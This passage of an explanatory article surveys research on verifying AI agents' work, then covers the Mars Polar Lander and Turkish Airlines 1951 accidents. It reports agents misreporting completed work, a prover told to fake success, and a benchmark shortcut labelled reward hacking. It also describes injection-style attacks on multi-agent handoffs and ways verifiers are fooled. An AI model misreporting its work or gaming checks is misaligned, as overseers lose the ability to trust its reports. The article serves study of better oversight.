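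Of the 93 lemmas added during the runs, 24 (26%) came from reviews. Xu and colleagues don't claim that 26% of the library was wrong, and some of the 24 were true but useless. They describe all 24 as derived from refutations, which is slightly inaccurate because three of the 36 reviews were approvals by Gemini. The other 69 lemmas came from proofs that nobody had verified either, and 25 of the 37 attempts never reached a verifier.

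The lemmas from reviews reached later provers. Of the library's answers to 1,469 queries, 174 (11.8%) cited at least one such lemma, and 168 of those went to the run with GPT-5.4 as the prover. That run never produced a proof that the coordinator sent for review, so all the review-derived lemmas it received came from the other two runs, through the shared library.

Xu and colleagues did not compare runs with and without the lemmas, so it is unknown whether the lemmas misled the prover. Their results do show that an error can keep spreading through the review that rejected it. The verifiers correctly rejected these attempts, but the system then stored parts of their criticism without the verdict. Leaving reviews out of the library would be the simplest fix, but it would also lose whatever useful mathematics they contain. Alternatively, the system could store the lemma with a label such as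 "established while refuting" a given proof.

### Judges that check one requirement at a time

Rajasekaran's contracts rest on the idea that a model judges work better against a concrete requirement than when it has to decide whether the work is good. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models judge against such requirements. In each of the 2,458 cases in its benchmark, RuVerBench, a judge receives an agent's output and a single requirement and answers whether the output meets it. Of these cases, 1,615 concern research reports and 843 concern full records of programming agents at work, which are about seven times as long on average.

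Two groups of people labelled every case independently. They agreed on 90.4% of cases, and the researchers rechecked the rest. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met requirements that the judge calls met and the share of unmet requirements that it calls unmet. A judge that always answers "met" scores 50%.

| | Research reports | Programming records |
|---|---|---|
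| Best model | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Human reference | 94.5% | 90.5% |

These models did about as well as the people, and far better than Advani's judges, which assessed whole customer-service runs and were swayed by confident closing words, though the tasks differ. Peng and colleagues also removed about 6% of the original requirements because they were ambiguous or impossible to check from the material provided, and a verifier in a working pipeline has to deal with those too. The models were noticeably weaker in some categories, such as requirements about how an agent used its tools, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1%.

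In one condensed example, a judge checked the wrong thing. An agent had a hidden instruction never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused and cited the rule. The judge was supposed to check that the agent did not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions, but it marked this requirement as met because the agent had refused to reveal secrets.

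A verifier that is 89.4% accurate on each requirement can still reject nearly all work when there are many requirements. Suppose a pipeline accepts a sprint only if the verifier confirms all 27 criteria, and its judgements are independent. It would wrongly reject a flawless sprint about 95% of the time, since the chance of confirming all 27 is 0.894²⁷, or about 5%. If one criterion is unmet, there is still about one chance in nine that the verifier overlooks that fault. These figures don't describe Rajasekaran's evaluator, which applied thresholds to four scores and had access to the running program. Repeating each judgement and taking the majority verdict helps, although Peng and colleagues found that each extra vote helps less than the one before.

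### Requirements that only look checkable

A designer might avoid some of these errors by giving a judge only the requirements that need one and checking the rest with ordinary code. In a system that enforces thousands of external rules, such as financial regulations, a model would probably have to sort the requirements. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tests whether models can do this.

Rhodes calls a requirement decidable if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts without interpretation. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. If a model wrongly classes materiality as decidable, the code might approve every disclosure that mentions any conflict. Rhodes calls this over-claiming. The opposite mistake, under-claiming, only wastes a call to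 a judge.

Four models sorted 832 such conditions. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but often disagreed on regulations. On one set of 73 rules for an AI agent, they all leaned towards over-claiming, classing conditions that needed judgement as decidable. Of the 24 such conditions, GPT-4o did this with 71%, Claude Sonnet 62%, Llama 3.1 46% and Claude Opus 29%. A newer reasoning model did worse, at 92%. When the four original models all agreed that a condition in this set was decidable, they were right only 83% of the time, compared with 97% on regulations.

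Rhodes attributes this to wording, because rules for agents look mechanical when they mention fields such as "customer_consent_logged". A program can easily confirm that such a field is set to true. But if the agent sets the field itself, the program confirms only that the agent reported the step as done.

The sample is small, since 71% of 24 is 17 conditions, and a language model assigned some of the reference labels. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are also old by now. The direction of the mistake should still worry a designer, because many pipelines send difficult cases to a stronger judge or a person, and a condition that a model has wrongly classed as decidable is never sent. Rhodes therefore lets code settle a condition only if the check reads data the agent can't change and its answer changes when that data does. The drawback is that fewer conditions qualify.

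### Four ways to return a verdict without checking

In the cases so far, a verifier could return an ordinary-looking verdict without having checked what mattered in four ways.

| How the check fails | Examples | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier reads the report and not the result | The shop's verifier reads a closing message; code reads a consent field that the agent filled in | Approves bad work |
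| The test is too shallow | A curl request succeeds while the button does nothing; ChatDev's faulty chess program compiles | Approves bad work |
| The verifier's tools can't settle the criterion | Claude can't see browser alerts or hear music | Approves what it can't examine, or guesses |
| The pipeline counts the verifier's own error as a verdict | A crash enters the record as "not approved" | Rejects good work if fail-closed, approves bad work if fail-open |

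Rajasekaran's lenient evaluator fits none of these rows because it examined the program and found the fault, so more access or a deeper test would not have changed its verdict. Gemini's three approvals are harder to classify, since its review may have been thorough but mistaken, or may have skipped the steps that mattered.

A designer can look for the first three faults by giving the verifier work with known defects and seeing whether it objects. The proof-search system's extractor happened to undergo such a test, because eight attempts in the library came from a trial in which the prover was told to invent an argument and claim success. The extractor took an average of 0.25 lemmas from each of these, compared with 3.82 from each genuine attempt. Defective work would not have exposed the fault in the system's verifiers, however, because a verifier that rejects everything passes such a test.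 To find that fault, the researchers would have needed to submit a proof they already knew to be correct.

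## Checkers that must produce evidence

Some newer designs accept a completion report only if a check has produced something that a person or program can inspect, such as a test output. FaithDetector compares reports with the record of an agent's actions, but even an accurate record can mislead. The shop's coding subagent did run a test that gave $90, but it ran the test on a copy that nobody would use. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that also examines the environment state.

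### From a finished run to a verdict

Agent-as-a-Verifier receives the task, the record of tool calls and their results, the agent's final answer and a copy of the files the agent left behind. An ordinary program coordinates six language-model roles, each in its own session. The roles can propose claims and run checks, but only the program can issue a verdict. It counts a crash or an unreadable reply from any role as no evidence, so these failures cannot lead it to approve an answer.

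The first role, the extractor, splits the run into claims and records which claims depend on others. In the shop example, the claims might be that a test returned $90, that pricing.py in the repository contains the fix, and that the checkout applies the discount once. The extractor works before any check runs, so it can't choose claims to suit the results.

A second role, the compiler, lists the conditions that would establish each claim. It marks each condition as mandatory or advisory, and states whether it can be decided from the record or requires checking the environment state. For the final claim, the compiler sees only the task and some information about the files before the run. It never sees the agent's account, so the agent cannot narrow the goal to "the tests I ran passed". In the shop example, one condition might be that a $100 basket costs $90 in the repository version.

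A critic then tries to describe a situation in which every condition on the list holds but the claim is false. For example, the duplicated line may be gone from pricing.py while another file also applies the discount. The critic also looks for conditions that would reject a correct result, such as a rule that only pricing.py may change. The compiler repairs the list each time the critic finds a flaw. If the critic can still find one after four rounds, the claim stays unverified.

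Three more roles handle each condition that survives. One proposes a way to check it, another runs the check and saves the output, and the third reviews whether the check was adequate and can order a rerun. The program combines the reviewed results into a verdict on the final claim.

| Verdict | When the program issues it |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every condition held on conclusive evidence, at least some of it from the environment state |
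| Supported | Every condition held, but some evidence was weaker, e.g. a reading of the code instead of a run |
| Partial | No mandatory condition failed, but a check could not run in the captured files, or an advisory condition failed |
| Unverified | A check broke down, or all the evidence came from the record |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence showed that a mandatory condition fails |

Evidence from the record can neither satisfy nor refute a condition about the environment state, so the shop subagent's $90 test would not count towards the condition about the repository. The verifier would have to run the repository version, which gives $81. It would then return the verdict "refuted" and save the failing basket as proof.

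### Choosing among 445 recorded runs

Sun and colleagues tested the verifier on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They used a public collection of five recorded runs per task, 445 in all, and rebuilt the final state of each run by replaying its commands. For each task, the verifier had to pick a run that passed the benchmark's own tests. Only 36 tasks had both passing and failing runs. Every run passed on 50 of the others, and every run failed on the remaining 3.

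The comparison was with LLM-as-a-Verifier, an LLM judge that reads transcripts in pairs and scores the runs.

| Method | All 89 tasks | The 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, same model as Agent-as-a-Verifier | 74 | 24 |
| LLM judge, strongest published setup | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | 80 | 30 |
| Best possible | 86 | 36 |

The new verifier leads the judge by six tasks when both use the same model, OpenAI's low-cost gpt-5.6-luna, but by only about two over the judge's best published result, which Sun and colleagues quote and did not rerun. The scoring also slightly favours the verifier. A task counts as solved if any top-ranked run passes, and runs tie more easily on the verifier's five-verdict scale than on the judge's fine-grained scores. A method that ranked every run equally would get 86, so the verifier's 80 may include tasks where it didn't separate a good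 run from a bad one.

The judge had trouble separating the runs. Of its 180 scores on the mixed tasks, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so very small differences often decided its choice.

### Checking an agent while it works

The verifier can also run alongside an agent, which submits claims as it works. The verifier returns any claim it refutes, along with the counterexample. In two of the three benchmarks below, an agent that tried to finish without a certificate had to continue, up to three times per final claim. The same agent also attempted every task without the verifier.

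| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | With verifier | Solved only with verifier | Solved only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

With one attempt per task in each condition, none of the three gains is quite statistically significant on its own. Across all three comparisons, the two conditions differed on 39 tasks, and the one with the verifier did better on 30 of them. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about once in a thousand times.

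It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the evidence, because the verifier also made runs take about ten times as long, and a plain agent that had to continue three more times might also have solved more tasks. The cleanest comparison is on CyberGym, where both versions had two hours per task, neither had to continue, and the gain was 16 points.

On one FrontierMath problem, the verifier's evidence did lead the agent to correct its answer. The agent initially gave the same wrong value with and without the verifier. The error was only about 10⁻¹⁵, too small for a numerical comparison to reveal, but the verifier refuted the value analytically.

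### A program that passed the benchmark and failed the task

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to write a program that finds the dominant eigenvector of a matrix *A*. An eigenvector *v* is a vector that *A* only scales, so *Av* = *λv* for some number *λ*, and the dominant eigenvector is the one whose *λ* has the largest magnitude. The program's output had to satisfy this equation within a tolerance, and the program had to run faster than a reference routine from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work.

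For 2×2 matrices with top row *a*, *b* and bottom row *c*, *d*, the agent wrote a shortcut that returns (*b*, *λ* − *a*) as the eigenvector, which is correct on paper. After trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one on which the shortcut fails. Both entries in the matrix's top row are about −5.4 × 10²³, and its bottom row is −0.53 and 0.93. Standard floating-point numbers of that size are about 67 million apart, so the small difference between *λ* and *a* was rounded to exactly zero, and the shortcut returned (−1, 0). The second components of *Av* and *λv* should then match, but they are 0.53 and 0. NumPy's routine passes the same check on this matrix.

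The benchmark gave the program full marks because its accuracy tests use only one random matrix of each size, with ordinary values. Its speed test runs 100 more matrices per size but does not check the answers. Agent-as-a-Verifier returned "refuted" and kept the matrix, so anybody who doubts the verdict can run the program on it.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task. The label has some support, because the agent kept the shortcut after its own stress test reported a failure on a 2×2 matrix. But the program may just contain a bug that the agent neglected, and few users would enter such a matrix. The verifier was right about the task as written, but the 445 runs were scored against the benchmark's tests, so a correct refutation like this one can only lower the verifier's score.

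### Program checks on a handoff

In Agent-as-a-Verifier, language models still decide what to check. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a model writes the requirements and ordinary code enforces them.

In the experiment, an orchestrator reads a request to choose values for three settings, such as those in a finance approval. The request contains two mandatory requirements, some preferences, background text and a withdrawn draft that looks like a rule. Two subagents propose values for their own settings, and a merger agent makes the final decision from the proposals and the orchestrator's handoff.

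The simplest handoffs were free text and structured JSON, with no check. In a third design, an LLM checker compared the decision with the JSON handoff. This checker fails open, because the program treats an unreadable verdict as no objection. The remaining designs used a manifest, which pairs each requirement, quoted word for word from the request, with a condition that code can test. For example, a rule that two payments together must not exceed a limit would become a sum and a maximum. Code discarded any item whose quotation did not occur in the request, and later tested the final decision against each remaining condition. The system allowed one repair of a rejected decision and refused to act if the repaired decision also failed.

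The table shows how often the system acted on a decision that broke a requirement. Each cell covers 48 tasks run with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Handoff | No attack | Requirement altered on the way | False policy given to a subagent | Merger told to ignore a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| JSON | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| JSON and LLM checker | 18.8% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
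| Unsigned manifest and code | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed manifest and code | 14.6% | 0% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed manifest with a perfect list | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Checking made the system safer mainly by making it refuse. Without an attack, the JSON handoff and the signed manifest each led to an acceptable decision in 43.8% of runs. The signed manifest replaced most of the bad decisions with refusals, which made up 39.6% of its runs.

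Chen and colleagues also had an LLM checker judge the same decisions as the code, but its judgments did not affect the outcome. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the code flagged 48 (78.7%) and the LLM checker 36 (59.0%). On 28 acceptable decisions, the code's false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points lower than the LLM checker's. The LLM checker was the same small model that ran the pipeline, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap. The code tests its conditions exactly, so it must have missed the other 13 violations because the manifest was incomplete or wrong.

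The advantage disappeared with better models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement in 2.8% of unattacked runs with plain JSON and 11.1% with signed manifests. Google's gemma-4-12b did so in 8.3% and 16.7%, respectively. These models seldom made mistakes that the code could catch, and the code enforced requirements that the orchestrator had copied incorrectly. In 8 of 36 tasks, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable manifest.

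### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code that a program computes from the exact contents of a message and a secret key. If anyone without the key changes the message, the signature no longer matches. In the column for altered requirements, the system with an unsigned manifest broke the original rule in 79.2% of runs because the code enforced the altered one. With a signed manifest, the system did not break the original rule in any run, because it detected the change and did not act.

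The signature shows that the list has not changed since the orchestrator's program signed it, but the list could already have been wrong. If the shop's coding subagent had signed its false report, "Fixed the double discount in pricing.py", the orchestrator would have known for certain who sent it but not that it was false.

Chen and colleagues tested this by adding one adversarial line to the request before the orchestrator read it, such as one that withdrew a requirement. Bad decisions with signed manifests rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. Every signature was valid, but each of those decisions followed from a list that was already wrong when the program signed it.

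They then tried a check before signing, which refuses if the list leaves out a sentence containing a word such as "must". It blocked all the bad decisions caused by the added lines, but also refused 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of ordinary requests. Some of those refusals were useful, since only 4 of the 22 requests refused with Qwen3-8B would otherwise have led to acceptable decisions. But the check's word lists drew on the same templates as the attacks, so a differently worded attack might get through.

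### Comparing claims with screenshots

Code can't test everything an agent does on someone else's website because it can't access the site's database. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a verifier for agents that click and type in a browser. It relies mainly on screenshots taken during the run as evidence.

The verifier gives two results. The process score, between 0 and 1, is the share of available points that the agent earned for carrying out each part of the task properly. The outcome is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the basket without logging in can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. An orchestrator should use only the outcome to decide whether to start the next step. The process score can help it choose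 between retrying and asking for the missing password.

People also confuse correct steps with a correct result. One annotator gave credit to an agent that had opened the right page of neighbourhood maps and extracted their names, then realised that the agent had never returned the list to the user. Another agent set every filter correctly in a search for the cheapest used Porsche, but chose a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results.

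To compare claims with screenshots, the verifier first writes its criteria from the task alone. It rates each screenshot's relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It then scores the criteria twice, once from the agent's recorded actions and once with the screenshots. If the scores differ, the difference can reveal an invented claim, and the screenshots take precedence. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened showed 2.8%.

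Rosset and colleagues compared the outcome verdicts with human labels on two sets of runs. The verifier approved 1% of the failed runs in the first set and 8% in the second, but it rejected about a third of the successful runs in both. Older verifiers approved between 22% and 60% of failed runs. With the same GPT-5.2 model as the new verifier, they approved between 7% and 28%, so part of the improvement comes from the model.

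An approval, like an agent's own report of success, is less reliable when few runs succeed. The published rates imply that about 17 of the 106 runs in the second set succeeded. The verifier approved about 19 runs, and about 7 of those had failed, so more than a third of its approvals were wrong. In the first set, more than half the runs succeeded, and nearly every approval was right.

The human labels are also uncertain. On the second set, the verifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. After reading the verifier's reasons, annotators changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. They may have noticed real mistakes, as the Porsche example suggests, or sometimes deferred to a confidently worded explanation.

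### Requirements that no program can test

A company may require a presentation to look professional or an argument to be coherent, and no fixed test can settle that. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, studied such requirements in investment banking, where agents produce spreadsheets and slides. Bankers judged 2,464 criteria across 24 tasks, and two bankers working independently agreed on 92.1% of the criteria.

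The verifier Gandalf is an agent that works in the same environment as the agent it grades. It can open the original files and run code on a copy, but can't change the work. AutoRubric, an existing verifier, reads only the transcript. The table gives the share of criteria that each judged wrongly.

| What the criterion requires | Gandalf | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|
| A stated value matches its source | 4.8% | 5.9% |
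| A calculated figure is right | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| A value agrees across sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| The visual presentation is right | 16.1% | 17.0% |
| All nine types of criterion | 9.2% | 11.1% |

Opening the files helped most with checking calculations, which a program can redo, and hardly at all with checking presentation. The overall gain was modest, perhaps because the transcripts already contained much of the evidence.

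In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) combined fixed program checks with LLM judges in a pilot of 47 runs, in which an 8-billion-parameter model answered questions that require linking several facts. The program checks, which run without model calls, made 8 of the 9 corrections. They issued 24 rejections and the LLM judges issued 3, so a third of each group's rejections led to corrections. Afoud and Wu warn against drawing statistical conclusions from so few runs.

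The program checks also approved a chain of wrong answers. On a question about an explorer's son, the agent named the wrong navigator at the second step and James Cook at the third. Each answer was of the right type and appeared in a retrieved document, and no check compared the steps. ChatDev's compilation test similarly passed the faulty chess program. Afoud and Wu suggest running a judge during development and turning each mistake it catches repeatedly into a program check. This can work for malformed answers, but not for a plausible name in the wrong place.

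### The price of evidence

Gathering evidence can take far longer than the work it supports. In the test on 445 runs, Sun and colleagues reported that producing a run cost $0.02 and took about three minutes, while certifying one took tens of minutes. The LLM judge needed a few seconds per comparison. The screenshot verifier makes about 65 model calls for a typical run.

Requiring evidence from a checker can be less expensive when the task is large. Gandalf graded all 24 banking tasks with Gemini 3 Flash for $9.81, about two-thirds of the $14.36 it cost to run the agents. Gandalf can inspect a file once and apply what it finds to many criteria, whereas AutoRubric resends the whole transcript for every criterion. Grading a single task with AutoRubric and GPT-5.4 cost $189.

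### Mistakes in the checks

An evidence-based verifier can run a check correctly but choose the wrong check. Rosset and colleagues found that models often added requirements the user hadn't stated. When a user asked for a concert and songs by the artists, an early version of their verifier also required ticket information and links, and marked down agents that had done what the user asked.

Agent-as-a-Verifier failed to pick a passing run in six of the 36 mixed Terminal-Bench tasks. In two, it could not run the decisive checks, one of which needed an image-segmentation model that its sandbox could not run. In two others, it rejected the only passing run because it read a clause of the task too literally. One of the rejected programs imported a standard Python module that was not on the task's list of libraries.

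In the last two, it approved a failed run after checking the result against something the agent had produced. For a database recovery task, it compared the recovered contents with the database the agent had repaired, so a mistake in the repair would have appeared in both. Sun and colleagues repeated some of the misjudged cases with a different model, gpt-5.6-terra. That model corrected several mistakes about where to look for evidence, but it also approved the database run and rejected the program with the extra import.

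## The false touchdown signal on Mars Polar Lander

Software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander was designed to stop the descent engines once a sensor in one of the legs showed contact with the ground twice in a row. It ignored any sensor that appeared to be broken. On 3 December 1999, the software most probably followed these rules and stopped the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Of the three sensor accidents, this one comes closest to premature termination, because a false landing signal led the software to end the powered descent early.

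Most of the evidence comes from the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space* (2000), by a review board that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) appointed. JPL managed the mission for NASA, with Lockheed Martin Astronautics as the main contractor, and seven of the board's 15 members were JPL staff. An outside team reached the same conclusion in NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), but it cites the board's report for the supporting tests, so its agreement adds little new evidence.

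Contact with the lander stopped at 12:02 p.m. California time, as planned, when the spacecraft turned to enter the atmosphere and its antenna pointed away from Earth. It was due to touch down near the Martian south pole at 12:14 and start sending data 24 minutes later. Engineers sent commands and listened for more than two months but never heard from it again.

### A stored signal

The lander slowed on a parachute, dropped its heat shield and unfolded three legs at an altitude of about 1,500 metres. It was then supposed to leave the parachute behind and descend on 12 engines. Each leg had a magnetic sensor that responded when the foot moved against the leg. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact or their thrust could tip the lander over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to stop them. This rule protected the lander if a sensor missed the touchdown, but it also meant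 a false signal from any leg could stop the engines too early.

To prevent an early shutdown, the software kept the shutdown command locked until the landing radar measured an altitude of 40 metres. However, it began reading the sensors, 100 times a second, before the lander entered the atmosphere. Whenever two consecutive readings from a leg showed contact, it set a stored value for that leg, the touchdown state, to "true" and never reset it to "false".

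The jolt of the legs unfolding could produce a false contact signal lasting some milliseconds. The sensor then correctly showed no contact, but the stored state stayed "true". About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked the sensors for faults using only their two latest readings, and the sensor passed because it was working properly again. The software then enabled the shutdown command, found a stored touchdown from a sensor that had passed the check, and stopped the engines.

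| Moment | Sensor reading | Stored touchdown state | Sensor health | Shutdown command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | No contact | False | Good | Locked |
| Legs unfold at about 1,500 m | Contact, for milliseconds | True | Good | Locked |
| After the jolt | No contact | True | Good | Locked |
| Lander reaches 40 m | No contact | True | Good | Unlocked, so the engines stop |

A sensor stuck permanently on "contact" would have done no harm, because at 40 metres the software would have marked it as failed and relied on the other two.

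At 40 metres the lander was descending at about 13 metres per second, and the engines were supposed to slow it to 2.4 by touchdown. Without them it would have fallen freely under Martian gravity, about 3.7 metres per second squared, and hit the ground a little over two seconds later at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 21.6 metres per second. At that speed its kinetic energy would have been about 80 times that of the planned touchdown. JPL's summary gives an impact speed of 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour), and a more detailed passage gives about 20.

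### How long the signals lasted

A false signal did damage only if two readings fell within it. The readings were 10 milliseconds apart, so a signal shorter than 10 milliseconds never covered two, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always did. Between those lengths, the result depended on when the signal began relative to the readings. A 12-millisecond signal would cover two readings about 20% of the time, and a 16-millisecond signal about 60%.

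In many tests of the lander's own legs and of an engineering model, the average signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, and most of the tests would have led to an early shutdown. But the model's legs had unfolded so often that engineers doubted they still behaved like the real ones, which unfolded for only the third time at Mars. So they ran two more tests on a lander intended for 2001, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The three legs produced signals of 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test, and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. Each test included one signal longer than 20 milliseconds, so the engines would have stopped early both times.

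Across those six signals, the average chance of covering two readings is 50%. If the legs behave independently, at least one of the three would store a false touchdown in 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, of landings. This estimate is rough because it rests on only six signals. The board, which also had the earlier tests, called a false touchdown on at least one leg "almost a certainty".

### The sentence missing from the software specification

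The system requirements for the whole spacecraft included a rule intended to prevent this. They required sensor readings to start before entry, to avoid the sudden changes in processor workload that had caused trouble on other missions. But they also prohibited using the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface. The project later changed the limit to 40 metres, about the lowest altitude at which the radar worked.

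Programmers worked from a separate software specification, which was supposed to carry over every requirement that concerned them.

| System requirement for the touchdown sensors | In the software specification? |
|---|---|
| Read each sensor 100 times a second | Yes |
| Do not use the readings until 12 metres (later 40) above the surface | No |
| Test each sensor before relying on it, and ignore any that appears to have failed | Yes |
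| Treat two consecutive contact readings from one sensor as a touchdown | Yes |

The specification still mentioned a switch for "touchdown event generation", and the programmers built one. It blocked the shutdown command until the lander descended to 40 metres, but the software could still record signs of a touchdown at any altitude.

JPL says only that the missing sentence "may have led" the designers to write the code this way. Even the original sentence might not have prevented the error, because it did not mention brief false signals or explain its purpose. A programmer could have taken "use" to mean stopping the engines. An instruction to discard every reading taken above 40 metres would have been much harder to misread. The 2001 lander team fixed the fault with a line of code that sets the touchdown state to "false" on each cycle, before the software checks the latest readings.

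### Why the tests missed the fault

Engineers saw the false signals in a test of the legs on 16 June 1997, two and a half years before the landing, but nobody recognised their importance. Two weeks later, colleagues formally reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the signals. JPL suggests that the mechanical engineers may not have passed on their results in time. A systems engineer who did hear of them might also have assumed that the 40-metre rule had solved the problem, since the jolt would be long over by then.

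The unit tests checked the software against its specification, so they couldn't reveal that a requirement was missing. Similarly, the code in Chen and colleagues' experiment couldn't enforce a requirement that the orchestrator had left off its list. Testers simulated a sensor stuck on "contact", and the software correctly ignored it and stopped the engines at the real touchdown. JPL says this gave the engineers some confidence in the software. The testers never simulated a sensor that switched on briefly and then recovered.

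The best opportunity to find the fault came on 4 June 1998, when technicians unfolded the legs on the spacecraft itself with the touchdown code running. The software recorded nothing, even when they pushed up on the feet to imitate a landing, because an error in a wiring drawing had left the sensors wrongly connected. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the feet again, and this time the software detected a touchdown. But they did not unfold the legs again, so they did not find out how the sensors behaved when the legs unfolded. JPL concludes that repeating the unfolding "might have detected" the fault.

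After JPL lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, it asked more than 50 senior experts to list everything that could go wrong with the lander. They identified a premature touchdown signal, which could shut the engines down early, as a possible cause of failure. Their review relied on design documents, test records and interviews, and Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing left them with no concerns. They issued their final report two days before the landing. If they had run the code with a brief false signal, they would have seen it store the signal as a touchdown.

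Tight budgets and long hours probably made these oversights more likely. The project had to deliver a lander for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, which had landed in 1997. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and many key technical areas each depended on one person. When reviewers raised questions, the project usually accepted Lockheed Martin's answers without an independent technical check.

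An engineer eventually found the fault by accident while testing the 2001 lander. He pressed the button that simulated touchdown too early, realised his mistake and released it. When the engines later shut down too soon, the team investigated and found that the software had stored the signal.

Blackburn, Busser and colleagues (2002) modelled the requirements of the touchdown software and automatically generated tests from the model. The tests exposed the stored signal. By then the cause was public, so this is weak evidence that the same method would have found the fault before launch. A model built from the incomplete specification could have left out the same rule.

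### How certain the board was

The board called the premature shutdown the most probable cause of the loss, but there are no data from the descent to confirm it. The lander did not transmit during the descent because the project had decided to pay only for what directly helped it land safely. The board accepted that reasoning for a single project but not for a programme that planned more landings, because engineers would learn little from a failure that returned no data. Photographs from orbit did not confirm the cause either, as the lander would have covered only one or two pixels.

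The board considered 33 possible failures and classed seven as plausible, meaning that neither the evidence on design and testing nor the available data could rule them out. The label did not indicate how probable they were. The plausible causes other than the engine shutdown were as follows.

| Possible cause | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Ground conditions too difficult for the lander and its two companion probes | Slopes at the scale of a spacecraft could have been too steep, but the three landing points were far apart |
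| A landing site that the lander could not survive | The worst slopes were in part of a crater that covered 5–10% of the expected landing area |
| Loss of control through the dynamics of the descent | Simplifications in the engineers' models could together have hidden a lack of control |
| Loss of control through a shift in the centre of mass | Fuel could have moved between the tanks, and engineers had relied mainly on analysis, not tests |
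| The parachute or upper shell landing on the lander | Simulations put the chance of their landing close enough at about 1% |
| A micrometeoroid damaging the heat shield | The modelling was uncertain but gave a low probability |

The case for the engine shutdown is stronger because engineers could reproduce the false signal and trace how the software would respond to it. That evidence applies only if the lander reached 40 metres in working order. NASA's team said that nobody could know whether the engines had ever started, but that if they had, an early shutdown was "almost certain". Harwood, a space journalist, quotes an official as saying, "had everything else worked perfectly, this one would have gotten us". In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board's chairman, Casani (2000), also acknowledged that the board couldn't rule out other causes without flight data.

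The loss of the two Deep Space 2 probes, which travelled on the same carrier as the lander, leaves some room for doubt. They were supposed to separate from the carrier and hit the ground about 60 kilometres from the lander, but they never made contact either, and an engine shutdown on the lander can't explain why they didn't. If the lander had never separated from the carrier, the probes wouldn't have separated either, so that single failure could explain all three losses. The board examined this possibility closely and considered it unlikely because the circuits that triggered the separation had passed their tests before launch.

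The probes could also plausibly have failed for separate reasons. The project had cancelled an impact test of a complete, powered probe, and NASA's team concluded that the probes were not ready for launch. The board found four plausible causes of their loss, including electronic or battery failure on impact, but could not determine which was most probable.

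## The faulty altimeter on Turkish Airlines flight 1951

Turkish Airlines flight 1951 crashed near Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009. Unlike Mars Polar Lander, which transmitted nothing during its descent, the aircraft carried two recorders that let investigators follow its last minutes almost second by second. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters gave a false height of −8 feet, while the other gave the correct height. The system that controls the engines relied on the false reading and cut their thrust as if the aircraft were about to touch down. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots, and 120 were injured.

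### Two altimeters and two automatic systems

A radio altimeter measures height by timing the echo of a radio signal sent to the ground. The Boeing 737-800 has one on each side, and each supplies the display of the pilot on that side. The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat, so the right autopilot was on, and it took its height from the right altimeter. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, normally takes its height from the left altimeter, whoever is flying. The Board says this arrangement was carried over from the original 737, whose designers gave priority to the captain's side, the left.

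Each altimeter's computer labels each height it sends as usable or not. The autothrottle switches to the right altimeter only if the left one's heights are labelled faulty. A height of −8 feet is impossible, since an aircraft on the ground shows between −2 and −6 feet, but it is within the range that the system can report. The left computer labelled the false height as normal, so the autothrottle kept using the left altimeter.

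The autothrottle has a mode called "retard flare", which moves the thrust levers to idle just before the wheels touch the runway. It starts when four conditions hold together:

- The radio height is below 27 feet.
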